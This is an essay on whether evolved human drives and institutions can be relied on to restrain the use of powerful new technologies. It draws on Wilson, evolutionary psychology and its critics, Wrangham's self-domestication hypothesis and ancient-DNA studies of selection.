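# Whether human nature has changed enough since prehistory to make restraint of new power reliable

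## The question and the terms it needs

Human nature is the set of psychological dispositions that people in all known societies tend to develop. Biologists, anthropologists and philosophers have long disagreed about how much of it has changed since prehistory, and the disagreement has had practical importance since the invention of nuclear weapons. Some writers on humanity's long-term future hold that people still have drives shaped in small foraging groups, and that it would be a mistake to count on self-restraint when a new technology gives them great power. Self-restraint means not using a power one has and could gain from. It can come from the person, the group around them, or an institution, which is a lasting set of rules with some means of enforcement, such as a court, a treaty or a marriage system.

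The argument runs like this:

1. Humans evolved drives for status, for resources and for the advantage of their own group.
2. Those drives have not changed much since.
3. Culture and institutions have not reliably overridden them.
4. So people will not reliably restrain their use of new power.

The first three steps are factual claims, and any one of them could be false while the others are true. The last step is a prediction that is supposed to follow from them.

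"Reliably" here means across nearly all actors and all years, a higher standard than most everyday restraint meets. Suppose, for illustration, that ten governments each hold a weapon whose single use would be a catastrophe, and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of holding back in any given year. If those chances are independent, the probability that all ten hold back for seventy years is 0.999 multiplied by itself 700 times, or about one half. With a yearly chance of 99 per cent, it drops below one in a thousand. Real governments watch and deter one another, so their choices are not independent and this calculation does not estimate the actual risk. It does show how someone can grant that nearly everyone behaves well nearly all the time and still accept step 4.

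### Who holds the argument

The best-known statement of the problem comes from Edward O. Wilson, the Harvard biologist who wrote *Sociobiology* (1975). On 9 September 2009, at an event with James Watson at Harvard's Sanders Theatre, the moderator asked whether humanity would solve the crises of the next hundred years. According to Harvard Magazine's *James Watson and Edward O. Wilson*, Wilson answered "Yes, if we are honest and smart", then said the real problem was that "we have paleolithic emotions; medieval institutions; and god-like technology", which he called "terrifically dangerous". People usually quote the line without his conditional yes.

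Wilson reworked the remark for *The Social Conquest of Earth* (2012). Milan (2013), in *Star Wars civilization*, transcribes the passage from page 7 of the hardback, where Wilson writes that humanity has made a "Star Wars civilization, with Stone Age emotions, medieval institutions, and god-like technology". In this version he drops the conditional yes and ends by calling people a danger to themselves and to the rest of life. Knight (2012), in a review also titled *The Social Conquest of Earth*, quotes a blunter sentence from the book: "Our instincts remain unprepared for civilization."

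The slogan's old emotions and outdated institutions correspond roughly to steps 2 and 3, but it gives no reason to believe either step. Wilson supplies some of the reasoning in *Is War Inevitable?*, a book extract printed in *Discover* magazine. He writes that farming brought far more food but "did not change human nature"; people multiplied until food ran short again and then fought over territory, as their ancestors had. His evidence for continuity here is mostly that populations kept growing to the limit of their resources. That is weak support for anything specific to humans, since he describes elk and wolves doing the same. It also fits the present badly, because most rich countries, where food is most plentiful, now have birth rates too low to replace their populations.

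By 2014 Wilson was calling this condition the "Paleolithic Curse". According to BBVA OpenMind's *We recommend “The Meaning of Human Existence”, de Edward O. Wilson* (2014), which presents his book of that year, the curse consists of genetic adaptations that served hunter-gatherers well but increasingly hinder an urban, technological society. Wilson thought the taste for tribal conflict was harmless when people work it off in team sports and deadly when it takes ethnic, religious or ideological form. So even he allowed that the same drive can lead to very different conduct.

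The anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse has given a more careful recent version. In *Inheritance*, Whitehouse (2024) names three biases that he says researchers have observed in all human societies: conformism (copying the customs of one's group), religiosity, and tribalism (passionate loyalty to groups). In a summary of the book published in the University of Oxford's *New Publication*, he writes that these predispositions "will only re-emerge each time a child is born". He agrees with Wilson on this but differs on culture. Whitehouse thinks that for thousands of years societies found ways to manage the biases and build on them, which allowed strangers to cooperate by the million. He worries that technology has now outpaced those methods. He argues that war was one of the strongest forces behind the growth of large societies, but that it can no longer benefit even the winners because weapons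 have become too destructive. He proposes extending tribal loyalty to all of humanity.

If Whitehouse is right, step 3 was false for much of history and has recently become true, or is becoming so. That supports the conclusion that restraint will be unreliable unless institutions catch up, which is weaker than Wilson's slogan suggests. The biases Whitehouse lists also only partly overlap with the drives in step 1. Tribalism covers group advantage, but conformism could support or undermine restraint, since people who copy their neighbours will copy restraint where it is the custom.

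The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu use a version of the argument to support moral enhancement, the proposed use of drugs, genetics or other biomedical means to improve people's moral motivation. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that it is "deeply unclear" whether humanity's social, political and technological systems are mature enough for the power that AI is about to give it. That doubt concerns step 3, and a person could share it without holding any view about the Stone Age.

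Step 1 has its own critics. The science journalist John Horgan replied to Wilson in Discover's *No, War Is Not Inevitable*, arguing that war is a cultural development and that the idea of a hereditary curse is both wrong and harmful. Khan (2012) took a middle position in the same exchange with *War Has Deep Roots in Human Nature, But It's Not Inevitable*.

### Selection, adaptation, heritability and mismatch

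Natural selection occurs when individuals differ, when they pass some of their differences on to their offspring, and when some of those differences affect how many offspring survive. The helpful variants then become more common over the generations without anyone intending it. An adaptation is a trait that exists because it helped its bearers survive and reproduce in the past. Selection has no foresight, and the reasons a trait spread may have since disappeared.

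Many adaptations appear only under certain conditions. Skin that can tan, for example, stays pale without strong sun. An evolved disposition is likewise a tendency, favoured by natural selection, that shows itself under some conditions and not others. A person can therefore have an evolved disposition to fight for the group yet never strike anyone.

Heritability, the term that causes most confusion, is the share of the differences among people in a particular population that goes with genetic differences among them. It does not measure how fixed a trait is. The number of fingers on a hand has a heritability near zero because nearly all the variation comes from accidents, even though genes guide how the hand develops. Height has a heritability of around 80 per cent in rich countries, but average height still rose by several centimetres over the twentieth century as children ate better and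 fell ill less.

Heritability also governs how fast selection can work. Breeders use the formula R = h²S, where S is the difference between the average parent and the population average, h² is the heritability, and R is the resulting change in the next generation's average. If a temperamental trait has a heritability of 0.4, and parents, weighted by how many children they have, exceed the population average by a hundredth of a standard deviation (the usual unit of spread), the average moves by 0.004 standard deviations per generation. Nobody would notice that in a lifetime. Over 440 generations in the same direction, the average would move by about 1.8 standard deviations, enough to make a person of average temperament in the old population quite unusual in the new one.

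That number of generations was chosen with farming in mind. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, going by the earliest fossils that most specialists assign to the species. Farming began about 11,000 years ago (Wilson rounds this to 10,000), and the first states arose about 5,000 years ago. At 25 years to a generation, that makes about 12,000 generations of the species, 440 of them since farming began and 200 since the first states. Before farming everyone lived by foraging, and many were nomadic foragers, who move often and store little. Nuclear weapons have existed for about three generations, which is too short a time for selection to have fitted human temperament to them to any significant degree, so the argument is sound on this point. The period since farming began is less than four per cent of the species' history, but the calculation above shows that it was long enough for change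 if selection pushed steadily in one direction. Geneticists have to find out from ancient and modern DNA whether it did.

Mismatch occurs when a trait that served its bearers in past environments serves them badly in a new one. Genetic Literacy Project's *Mismatch of bodies and brains* (2025) reports an example from the evolutionary anthropologist Colin Shaw. The body's stress response floods the blood with adrenaline and cortisol, which suits a person facing an occasional lion. Modern pressures set off the same response without requiring anyone to run. Shaw and his co-author Daniel Longman go further and argue that industrial life has severely compromised human survival and reproduction over the past 300 years. As a claim about the whole period, this is hard to square with the more than tenfold growth of the world's population in that time, but the stress example does not depend on it.

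The borrowed term "mismatch" fits the argument about power loosely. A ruler who craves rank and acquires a terrible weapon may benefit greatly from it, so the craving is not mismatched in the strict sense. The argument depends instead on a drive that still benefits the person who follows it but now does enormously more harm to others, and natural selection offers little protection against that.

### Genes, behaviour and dependability

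Disputes about human nature often confuse the questions of whether genes have changed, whether behaviour has changed, and whether the changed behaviour will last under new conditions. These questions need separate answers. A small genetic change could leave behaviour as it was, and behaviour could change drastically within a year, far too fast for genetic change to play any part, and then change back.

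Parking in Manhattan shows how much people's conduct can change while their dispositions stay the same. Diplomats at the United Nations had immunity from parking fines, and between November 1997 and the end of 2002 they ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets. *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) uses the city's records to compare 149 countries. Kuwait's diplomats averaged 249 unpaid violations each per year and Egypt's 141, while Norway's, Sweden's and Canada's had none. In the autumn of 2002 the city gained the right to take away the diplomatic plates of cars with three or more unpaid violations. Unpaid violations fell at once by about 98 per cent, with Kuwait's average dropping to 0.15 and Egypt's to 0.33.

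The crackdown that autumn changed the penalty for giving way to an old temptation, not the diplomats' nature. Before it, none of the diplomats faced penalties, yet some behaved impeccably. Fisman and Miguel attribute this difference to norms carried from home, because diplomats from countries that experts judged more corrupt committed more violations.

The same records are less encouraging about whether good behaviour is dependable. Before the crackdown, diplomats' violations rose the longer they stayed in New York, and the steepest proportional rise was among those from the least corrupt countries, though from a very low base. Good habits had begun to weaken where breaking the rule went unpunished. Fisman and Miguel could not tell whether the better behaviour after 2002 would have lasted without the threat of losing their plates. That threat worked because the city had power over the cars,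 and no higher authority has comparable power over governments that hold dangerous technologies.

### What would count as evidence

Step 1, that the drives evolved, gains support if they appear in every well-described society, including nomadic foragers, and in children before much teaching could have instilled them. In a study of conformism, Whitehouse and his colleagues showed 57 children aged four and five a video of a woman tapping and twirling objects. The children copied her more faithfully when her actions achieved nothing than when an object ended up in a box. That fits an early urge to copy custom for its own sake, but all the children were tested at a single laboratory in Texas, so the claim about all societies has to rest on other work. Comparison with other species also helps, though less than it seems to. Wilson stresses the similarity between raids by young male chimpanzees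 and by young men, but concedes that not enough is known to tell whether the two species inherited the pattern from a common ancestor or evolved it separately.

A drive would count as evidence against step 1 if it appeared only where people have stored food or herds to fight over, or if children had to be taught it. But because dispositions show only under certain conditions, anyone can explain away a peaceful society by saying that conditions there did not bring the disposition out. The claim is testable only if its defenders say beforehand which conditions should bring it out.

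Populations that separated long ago provide a useful test of step 2, the stability of the drives. According to Wilson, people began to spread out of Africa roughly 60,000 years ago, and the first wave reached New Guinea and Australia. If the descendants of groups that separated so long ago show the same dispositions, those dispositions most likely predate the separation and have lasted, although similar conditions can also produce similar habits independently. Signs of steady selection on gene variants that influence temperament would count against stability if the variants' effects are large enough to change behavior.

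Evaluating step 3 requires cases where people had both the power and a reason to use it, since an institution that nobody was tempted to defy has not been tested. Failures under temptation support the step, and long stretches of compliance by many different actors, some of them hostile to one another, count against it. The cause of the restraint also affects how long we can expect it to last. Wilson grants that violent conflict between states has declined drastically since the Second World War, and he credits the nuclear standoff in part. Someone who thinks fear caused the decline will expect the peace to end if the fear fades.

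The most direct test of step 4 is whether those who could have gained by using earlier dangerous technologies held back. But a poor record of restraint would not by itself confirm the evolutionary explanation. Nick Spencer, reviewing *Inheritance* for the *Church Times*, doubted that conformism explains the failure to deal with climate change any better than the standard collective-action problem does. In such a problem, each party gains by leaving the sacrifice to others, so none makes it and all end up worse off. Perfectly calm and rational beings with no tribal past could reach the same result. If such problems drive the misuse of new power, step 4 could be true even if steps 1 and 2 were false, and changing incentives would do more good than changing human nature.

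## How evolutionary psychology argues that the mind has stayed the same

Wilson gave little evidence for step 2, the claim that the drives have not changed much since prehistory. Evolutionary psychology, the study of the mind as a product of natural selection, offers a more general argument for it. The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides, who led the field's best-known school at the University of California, Santa Barbara, developed this argument from the late 1980s onward. In their primer *Evolutionary Psychology* (1993), they wrote that "our modern skulls house a stone age mind". Their reasoning applies to any complicated mental trait, so it does not depend on studies of status-seeking or group loyalty in particular.

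### Why complicated mechanisms change slowly

Tooby and Cosmides think of the mind as a large collection of specialised mechanisms, much as the body has a heart to pump blood and a liver to break down poisons. One recognises faces, another picks out safe food, and another deals with threats. Building any of them takes many genes working together, often hundreds or thousands. In *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) compare such a mechanism to a car engine. A slightly better or worse part changes how well the engine runs, but a radically different part stops it unless someone redesigns the neighbouring parts at the same time.

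Each child receives a random half of each parent's genes, so a large set of genes that work together is hard to pass on intact when some people lack part of it. Suppose a mental mechanism needs the right version of 50 genes, and a child has a 90 per cent chance of inheriting the right version of each. The chance of inheriting all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about one in 200. Even at 99 per cent per gene, about four children in ten would lack at least one. A mechanism that needs so many genes works dependably only if almost everyone has almost all of them. Tooby and Cosmides conclude that complex mental mechanisms must be close to universal, and that inherited differences among people are mostly differences of degree.

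The many coordinated differences between men's and women's bodies are consistent with this argument, because both sexes carry nearly all the genes for building either kind of body, and a single gene on the Y chromosome determines which one develops. In alligators, the temperature of the egg determines sex instead. By this reasoning, humanity could not contain one population of born conquerors and another of born pacifists, each with its own separately evolved psychology.

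Selection has to build a new mechanism piece by piece, and each piece must become common before later pieces that rely on it are useful. Population geneticists estimate that a helpful variant takes roughly (2/s) × ln(2N) generations to spread from a single copy to nearly everyone, where s is the reproductive advantage each copy gives and N is the size of the breeding population. If N is 10,000, an advantage of 1 per cent gives about 2,000 generations, or 50,000 years. An advantage of 5 per cent, which is very strong selection, gives about 400 generations, nearly all the time since farming began. A mechanism that needs dozens of successive pieces would take far longer. In *Evolutionary Psychology and the Generation of Culture, Part I*, Tooby and Cosmides (1989) therefore consider it no more plausible that a whole new mental mechanism has evolved since the Pleistocene, which ended about 11,700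 years ago, than that a new organ like the eye has.

The primer overstates how long our ancestors were hunter-gatherers by putting it at most of the last 10 million years, which is longer than the human and chimpanzee lines have been separate. The argument still holds, because farming covers only a small part of the species' history.

### What can still change

Tooby and Cosmides acknowledge that this argument concerns the basic design of a mechanism and leaves its strength open. They suppose, for example, that everyone has a mechanism governing aggression but that some people inherit a "shorter fuse". They also accept that selection may have moved the average in particular populations, since the best threshold for anger probably differed from place to place, though they expect such shifts to be slow and to need long periods of stable conditions. Single genes can spread too, such as the variant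 that lets adults in milk-drinking cultures digest lactose and the sickle-cell variant that protects against malaria, both of which they mention.

Evolutionary psychologists supported the claim that everyone has the same mental mechanisms with genetic surveys of the time, in which 85 per cent of human genetic variation lay within local groups and only 7 per cent between "races". Those figures are consistent with the claim, but averages could still differ between populations or periods, because small shifts in the frequency of many variants can add up.

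Differences in a mechanism's strength can matter a great deal. Suppose temper follows a bell curve and only people more than two standard deviations above the average, about 2.3 per cent, turn violent in some situation. If the average drops by one standard deviation and the threshold stays the same, the share falls to about 0.13 per cent, a seventeenth of what it was, though nobody has gained or lost a mechanism. People would notice the difference, but a country of ten million would still contain about 13,000 such people, and reliable restraint would depend on keeping a catastrophic weapon away from every one of them.

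Tooby and Cosmides also distinguish innate psychology, the mechanisms everyone shares, from manifest psychology, what people actually think, feel and do in their circumstances. They expect selection to favour minds that become aggressive when others exploit peaceful people, and peaceful when others punish aggression. Such people would restrain themselves while punishment was reliable, but might stop when it lapsed, as some of the diplomats in New York did with their parking.

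### From an ancestral problem to a test

Evolutionary psychologists start with a problem that human ancestors faced again and again and that affected how many children they left. They work out what information a mind would need to solve it, predict a mechanism that uses that information, and look for signs of the mechanism in living people. Tooby and Cosmides argue in *The Past Explains the Present* (1990) that it does not matter whether the trait is useful now. They doubt, for example, that leaders who started modern wars, or people who volunteered for them, had more descendants as a result. Counting descendants today would therefore not reveal whether a disposition to fight evolved.

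A test is strong when its prediction is specific, would be fairly unexpected without the theory, and differs from what rival explanations predict. Results from infants and from very different societies also help. The primer mentions babies less than ten minutes old who turned their eyes and heads toward face-like patterns but not toward scrambled versions. A questionnaire given to students in one country is much weaker evidence, as is a finding that common sense would have predicted.

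Some popular evolutionary explanations fail simple checks. *Is a Non-evolutionary Psychology Possible?* (Nettle and Scott-Phillips, 2023) discusses the idea that people have an unregulated appetite for sugar and fat because both were scarce in the past, which is supposed to explain obesity. Psychologists have known for decades that people do regulate how much sugar they eat. In the West, obesity also mainly affects the poor, while people who can afford whatever food they like are much more likely to be slim. The claim that people have a limitless appetite for power because foragers never had much of it has the same form and should be checked in the same way.

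Tooby and Cosmides use sexual jealousy as an example. Among ancestral humans, a man whose partner had sex with someone else risked raising another man's child, while a woman whose partner fell in love with someone else risked losing his help. The psychologist David Buss predicted from this that men would mind sexual infidelity more and women emotional infidelity more. In a 1992 study, he and his colleagues asked American students whether it would upset them more to imagine a partner having passionate sex with a rival or forming a deep emotional attachment to one. About 60 per cent of the men chose the sex, compared with 17 per cent of the women. Later studies have repeatedly found a gap in the same direction.

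The prediction was specific and the result fits it, but the philosopher David Buller offers a rival explanation in Scientific American's *Evolution of the Mind*. He suggests that both sexes may have the same capacity for jealousy, which responds to how much an affair threatens the relationship, and that both believe men are more likely to have sex without emotional involvement. A woman's sexual infidelity would then seem a greater threat than a man's. Buller points out that gay men, who as a group are less inclined to see sexual infidelity as a threat to a relationship, are even less likely than heterosexual women to find it more upsetting than emotional infidelity. Buss himself has described German attitudes to extramarital sex as more relaxed than American ones, and only about a quarter of German men find sexual infidelity more upsetting, so most gave the answer that the theory predicts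 for women.

A defender could reply that the male mechanism responds to local customs or the sex of the partner. That may be true, but a theory can fit any result if its defenders add such conditions after seeing the data. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to measure what people believe about infidelity and then compare men and women who believe the same things. Buss and Buller agree that jealousy is a shared human capacity, but disagree about whether evolution gave it a different design in each sex.

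### Objections and replies

Buller also objects that evolutionary psychologists describe ancestral problems either too vaguely to be useful or too precisely to be more than guesses. Every species that mates has to attract partners, but male bowerbirds do it by building decorated bowers and male hangingflies by offering captured prey, so knowing the problem doesn't tell us how humans solve it. A more precise description would require knowledge of Pleistocene social life, which left few traces. Nettle and Scott-Phillips consider the usual assumptions uncontroversial, since ancestral humans certainly lived among solid objects, two sexes, allies and threats. That is fair, but these assumptions are vague, and knowing that foragers had rivals tells us almost nothing about what a president will do with a nuclear arsenal.

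Buller thinks the phrase "Stone Age mind" is wrong about both the distant and the recent past. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp traced several human emotional systems, including fear and rage, back to before the first mammals. Their age makes the phrase inaccurate but supports the argument that the mind has stayed the same, because a system that has lasted more than 200 million years is unlikely to have vanished in the last 11,000. On the recent past, Buller notes that selection has radically altered life-history traits, such as age at first reproduction, in some populations in as few as 18 generations, which would be about 450 years for humans. But these traits vary by degree, and Tooby and Cosmides never claimed that such traits stay the same.

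Kevin Laland, a biologist at the University of St Andrews, makes a similar case in Scientific American's *Fast-Evolving Brains Helped Humans out of the Stone Age*. He cites hundreds of changes in the human genome within tens of thousands of years, some in genes active in the brain, and finds it implausible that none affected how the brain works, though he grants that rapid brain evolution is not inevitable. But a gene active in the brain may have spread for reasons unrelated to behaviour, so the number of changes alone does not establish that temperament changed. Ancient DNA allows a more direct check.

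Laland adds that people have built environments to suit themselves, and that if they were badly adapted to cities, their numbers should have shrunk when they moved there. But some cities grew only because newcomers kept arriving. London, for example, recorded more burials than baptisms through most of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Disease explains much of this excess, and neither the deaths nor the later growth is much evidence about self-restraint.

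Subrena Smith, a philosopher at the University of New Hampshire, argues in *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?* (2019) that evolutionary psychology's method cannot work because of the "matching problem". To explain a present mechanism by past selection, a researcher has to show that it does the job for which selection favoured an ancestral mechanism, that it descends from that mechanism, and that it does the job because of that descent. Minds do not fossilise, so it is hard to see how anyone could show this. Similar experiences might also have produced similar mechanisms in ancient and modern brains without any specific design being inherited genetically.

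In *Why Evolutionary Psychology (Probably) Isn't Possible* (2020), a summary for general readers from ProSocial World, Smith adds that nobody knows how to count mechanisms. Escaping predators could be one problem or several smaller ones, each with its own mechanism. Researchers who identify a mechanism by the behaviour it causes, and the behaviour by the mechanism behind it, are reasoning in a circle. Maung has since extended the objection to evolutionary explanations of mental disorder in *The matching problem for evolutionary psychiatry*.

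In ProSocial World's *Is Evolutionary Psychology Impossible?*, an evolutionary psychologist accepts most of Smith's premises but uses one of her examples against her. Smith considers the eye-blink reflex a plausible adaptation, partly because birds and all groups of mammals have it. The psychologist argues that comparing species can therefore show what human ancestors had, and that researchers already do this to study maternal care, disease avoidance and emotional expression. Scientists also routinely accept the best available explanation without direct proof of everything it implies. The psychologist concedes that comparison is little help with abilities only humans have, such as language, and that the field probably uses it too little.

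Both sides agree that reading, though complex and useful, is not an adaptation, because many populations never had it. If everyone on Earth could read and had forgotten that people once could not, someone using the method might wrongly conclude that reading is an evolved ability. So finding a trait in every living society is, on its own, weaker evidence of an adaptation than it seems.

Nettle and Scott-Phillips doubt that the quarrel is really about evolution. They list five commitments of the Santa Barbara school:

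- the mind consists of mechanisms;
- these respond to the environment;
- they serve functions;
- natural selection produced those functions, and researchers should use that fact to predict what they will find;
- each mechanism is specialised for a narrow task.

In their view, a psychology would be non-evolutionary only if it abandoned the idea of function, and they know of none that does. The real dispute is over how specialised our inherited abilities are. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks people inherit social motives, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and general learning abilities. She thinks culture builds much of the rest from these, including the ability to understand other minds. If she is right, culture could rebuild those parts in a few generations. And if nearly all psychology counts as evolutionary, calling a theory evolutionary doesn't show that any particular drive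 is old.

They also answer critics who complain about missing evidence from the past. They argue that evolutionary psychologists want to know how mental mechanisms work now and use evolutionary theory as a source of hypotheses, so the scarcity of facts about extinct humans is a "red herring". This is a reasonable defence of the research, but Wilson cannot use it, because step 2 is a claim about history. If the historical evidence is poor, confidence in that step should drop.

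In *Illusory Riches*, the philosopher Chris Haufe (2025) describes the study of evolution as the study of how populations change over time, and argues that evolutionary psychologists make claims about the past without the evidence biologists normally require. That evidence is hard to collect from humans. He concludes that what science knows about the human past leaves room for a far wider range of human possibilities than evolutionary psychology suggests. His conclusion follows, but the gap in the evidence means the mind may have stayed the same or changed.

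In *Hardwired Psychology and Moral Change* (2025), the philosopher Federico Bina holds that human cognition has changed significantly since the Pleistocene, above all in the last few centuries and decades, and that no fixed, universal psychology exists. He rejects the view that short-sightedness and tribalism are rigidly fixed in human genes and brains. Change that recent must be mostly cultural, because a few centuries span only a dozen or so generations. Some researchers link such psychological differences to markets and marriage customs. Tooby and Cosmides would class this change as manifest psychology, so the disagreement is partly about which level of psychology to call human nature.

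Bina also sees no reason why people could not become still more cooperative, inclusive and trusting. They could, but Whitehouse warns that the old biases re-emerge with every child. It is also much easier to show that improvement is possible than that it will be reliable.

### Which claims about drives need the method

Much of the argument about power does not depend on evolutionary psychology. Anthropologists and historians can check whether people compete for rank, gather resources and favour their own group in foraging bands, farming villages, kingdoms and industrial states. If people do so in every kind of society, there is good reason to expect the same of those who control a new technology, whether the behaviour is inherited or learned.

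The contested method starts to matter when someone makes a claim about conditions that no society has tried. Suppose a reformer expects rivalry to fade under a new way of raising children or choosing leaders. Observation of known societies cannot rule this out, because they may all share some condition, such as scarcity, that produces rivalry and that the reform would remove. To show that the drive would survive, a critic needs evidence that it develops even without that condition, which requires a theory of how the mechanism works. Claims that human loyalties fit bands of a few dozen people, or that a particular kind of threat will set off a particular response, also require such a theory. Buller's and Smith's objections damage these claims most.

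We cannot tell from the observations or the universality argument whether the drives have grown stronger or weaker since the Pleistocene. Studying living foragers cannot settle the question, because they live as long after the Pleistocene as everyone else, and selection may have acted on their ancestors too. To find out, researchers have to examine genes.

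## Whether natural selection has changed human temperament

The evidence for the oldest change in human temperament that anyone has argued for in detail comes mostly from bones. Richard Wrangham, a Harvard anthropologist who has long studied chimpanzees, thinks *Homo sapiens* has been growing less hot-tempered since the species began, about 300,000 years ago. If he is right, late Stone Age foragers were already less hot-tempered than their ancestors, and whether human drives have changed since prehistory depends on which part of prehistory one means.

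### Self-domestication

Reactive aggression is hot-tempered violence in response to a threat, such as a punch in a bar quarrel. Proactive aggression is planned violence for a goal, such as an ambush. They depend on different brain mechanisms, so selection could weaken one without changing the other. Wrangham (2019), in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, argues that selection made humans much less prone to reactive aggression, a process he calls self-domestication, while their capacity for planned killing may have stayed high.

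The term "self-domestication" comes from a comparison with farm animals. Domesticated mammals tend to share a set of features that biologists call the domestication syndrome. When the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes and mink, choosing the parents only for docility, the animals developed several of these features. The anthropologist Helen Leach found in *Homo sapiens* four of the features that archaeologists use to recognise a domesticated species from its remains: a smaller body, a shorter face with smaller teeth, less difference between the sexes, and a smaller brain. Skulls from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, about 315,000 years old and the earliest known from our lineage, already have shorter faces, smaller teeth and smaller brow ridges than those of earlier humans. Brains, however, did not shrink until the end of the Pleistocene, some 300,000 years later, which makes it harder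 to argue that one process caused both changes.

Wrangham adds that people fight within their own groups between a hundred and a thousand times less often than wild chimpanzees and bonobos do. This is good evidence that humans are calmer than their closest living relatives, but it doesn't show when they became calmer, because earlier human species may have been just as calm.

Any explanation has to deal with the advantages of being a bully. In most primates that live in groups with several males, the best fighter becomes the alpha male and fathers more offspring than his rivals. Wrangham assumes that our ancestors lived this way too. If so, something must have made the best fighters lose this advantage in *Homo sapiens* but not in Neanderthals, who do not show the syndrome.

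He compares nine explanations and finds that most cannot do this. Females may have preferred gentler mates, but a dominant male could have forced himself on them, as male chimpanzees and baboons do. Hunters may have refused to work with a bully, but he could have eaten what they caught, as male lions eat what lionesses kill. Bigger brains may have brought more self-control, but a self-controlled alpha male still gains by attacking his challengers. Weapons would have let weaker men kill a strong one safely, but people at Schöningen in Germany had well-balanced spears at least 400,000 years ago, and other human species were armed too.

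Wrangham thinks language made the difference. Chimpanzees can kill one of their own in a group attack, but they cannot tell each other whom they want dead, find out who agrees and arrange a time and place. Once men could do this, several weak fighters could kill a strong one by surprise at little risk to themselves. Anthropologists have recorded such executions among nomadic foragers on every continent where they lived. The victims were often aggressive bullies, and the killings usually came after milder ways of restraining a would-be dominator had failed. Because the killers planned these executions, such selection would have worked against hot temper but not against cold calculation.

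Wrangham would like someone to calculate how many executions the change required. The breeders' formula R = h²S gives a rough answer. Suppose that in each generation people killed only the most aggressive man in every 10,000 before he had children. The remaining men would be 0.0004 standard deviations calmer on average than the whole group. Mothers supply half of a child's genes and nobody was selecting them, so the average parent would be only 0.0002 calmer. With a heritability of 0.4, average aggressiveness would fall by 0.00008 standard deviations per generation, or about one standard deviation over 12,000 generations.

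So the hypothesis can hold even if executions were rare, but only if they continued for an extremely long time without opposing selection. There probably was some opposing selection, because bullies who escaped execution may have had more children than other men. In a breeding population of 10,000, chance changes in gene frequencies alone could also move the average by about half a standard deviation in either direction over the same period.

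The domestication syndrome is also in doubt. Wrangham acknowledges that its features vary unpredictably between species and that biologists are unsure what produces them. Belyaev's foxes came from stock that fur farms had bred for decades, and some traits attributed to his experiment, such as white patches, had appeared in farmed foxes before it began. Human faces and teeth may have shrunk for several unrelated reasons, such as changes in diet. Wrangham replies that no other selective pressure is known to produce the whole set of features, but this argument holds only if the features form a set.

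Some genetic evidence suggests that natural selection has changed human temperament. Some researchers have found variants in genes associated with domestication that occur in *Homo sapiens* but not in Neanderthals or Denisovans, another extinct group of humans. One hypothesis is that domestication alters neural crest cells, which appear early in an embryo and help to form both the face and the adrenal glands, so a single change could affect both looks and temper. But if nearly everyone alive carries these variants, researchers have no group without them for comparison, so it is hard to show that the variants make people slower to anger.

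If the hypothesis is true, it has limited relevance to the argument about power. People who are slow to anger are less likely to use a terrible weapon in a rage, but a government that decides to use one after months of meetings is committing proactive aggression, which the executions would not have reduced.

### What ancient DNA shows about the last 10,000 years

Farming and states are far too recent to have contributed to the changes Wrangham describes. For this later period, geneticists can compare the DNA of people who lived at different dates and see which variants became more common. But variants can also spread for reasons unrelated to their usefulness. When farmers from Anatolia moved across Europe about 8,000 years ago, any variant that was more common among them became more common in Europe. Variants also become more or less common by chance, especially in small populations.

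The largest attempt to solve this problem is Akbari, Perry and colleagues' *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (2026). They analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East, spread over 18,000 years, and 6,438 modern people. They used the similarities between people's genomes to predict how common each variant should have been in each population, then tested whether knowing when people lived improved the prediction. Migration and mixture affect these similarities, so a steady trend in a variant's frequency that the similarities cannot explain is evidence of directional selection, which is natural selection that keeps changing the frequency in the same direction.

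The team found directional selection at 479 places in the genome, each with a probability of selection above 99 per cent. Earlier scans of ancient DNA had found 12 such places, and later 21. Ali Akbari, the lead author, told the New York Times that it took "about two years to convince myself this was real" (Zimmer 2026). His caution was reasonable, since the team could not confirm 20 of the 38 places that earlier scans had reported, mostly because those scans seem not to have corrected fully for population mixture. To check their own method, the team simulated European history without directional selection, and the simulations did not produce the pattern seen in the real data.

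Selection at these places was typically modest, with an advantage of a little under 1 per cent. At that strength, a variant that made up a tenth of the copies in the population 10,000 years ago would make up about a third today.

The team also compared the kinds of trait affected by the selected variants with those affected by comparable random variants. Variants involved in blood, immunity and inflammation were 5.7 times as prominent among the selected variants. For 13 behavioural traits the ratio was 1.23, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.99 to 1.46. The team therefore did not detect any enrichment for behavioural traits, though the interval allows for either no extra selection or a moderate amount. For mental, psychiatric and nervous-system traits the ratio was 0.99, with an interval from 0.90 to 1.08.

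### Polygenic scores and their limits

This test can miss a trait that depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects, because selection on the trait may barely move any one of them. Akbari and colleagues therefore also used polygenic scores. A polygenic score is a sum over many gene variants that predicts a trait, with each variant weighted by its association with the trait in living people. Many of the scores had shifted a long way in ancient West Eurasia. Here is the change per 10,000 years for some of them, measured in standard deviations of the score among modern people:

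| Trait the score predicts today | Change per 10,000 years |
|---|---|
| Light skin | +1.80 |
| Household income | +1.12 |
| Intelligence-test scores | +0.74 |
| Years of schooling | +0.63 |
| Bipolar disorder | −0.63 |
| Smoking | −0.68 |
| Schizophrenia | −0.74 |
| Body fat percentage | −1.04 |

The scores for income, intelligence tests and schooling shifted mostly before about 2,000 years ago, and the shifts involve a great many variants. The schizophrenia signal disappeared only after the team removed 825 regions of the genome, which explains how that score could shift so much although the individually selected variants showed no enrichment for psychiatric traits.

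Nobody in the Bronze Age had a household income in the modern sense, took an intelligence test or stayed at school for 16 years, so selection must have acted on other traits that involved some of the variants behind these scores. The variants that raise the schooling and intelligence scores are closely tied to variants that lower the risk of type 2 diabetes, which makes it harder to tell which traits selection favoured. According to the Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution*, it is not yet clear what made each gene advantageous in prehistoric conditions.

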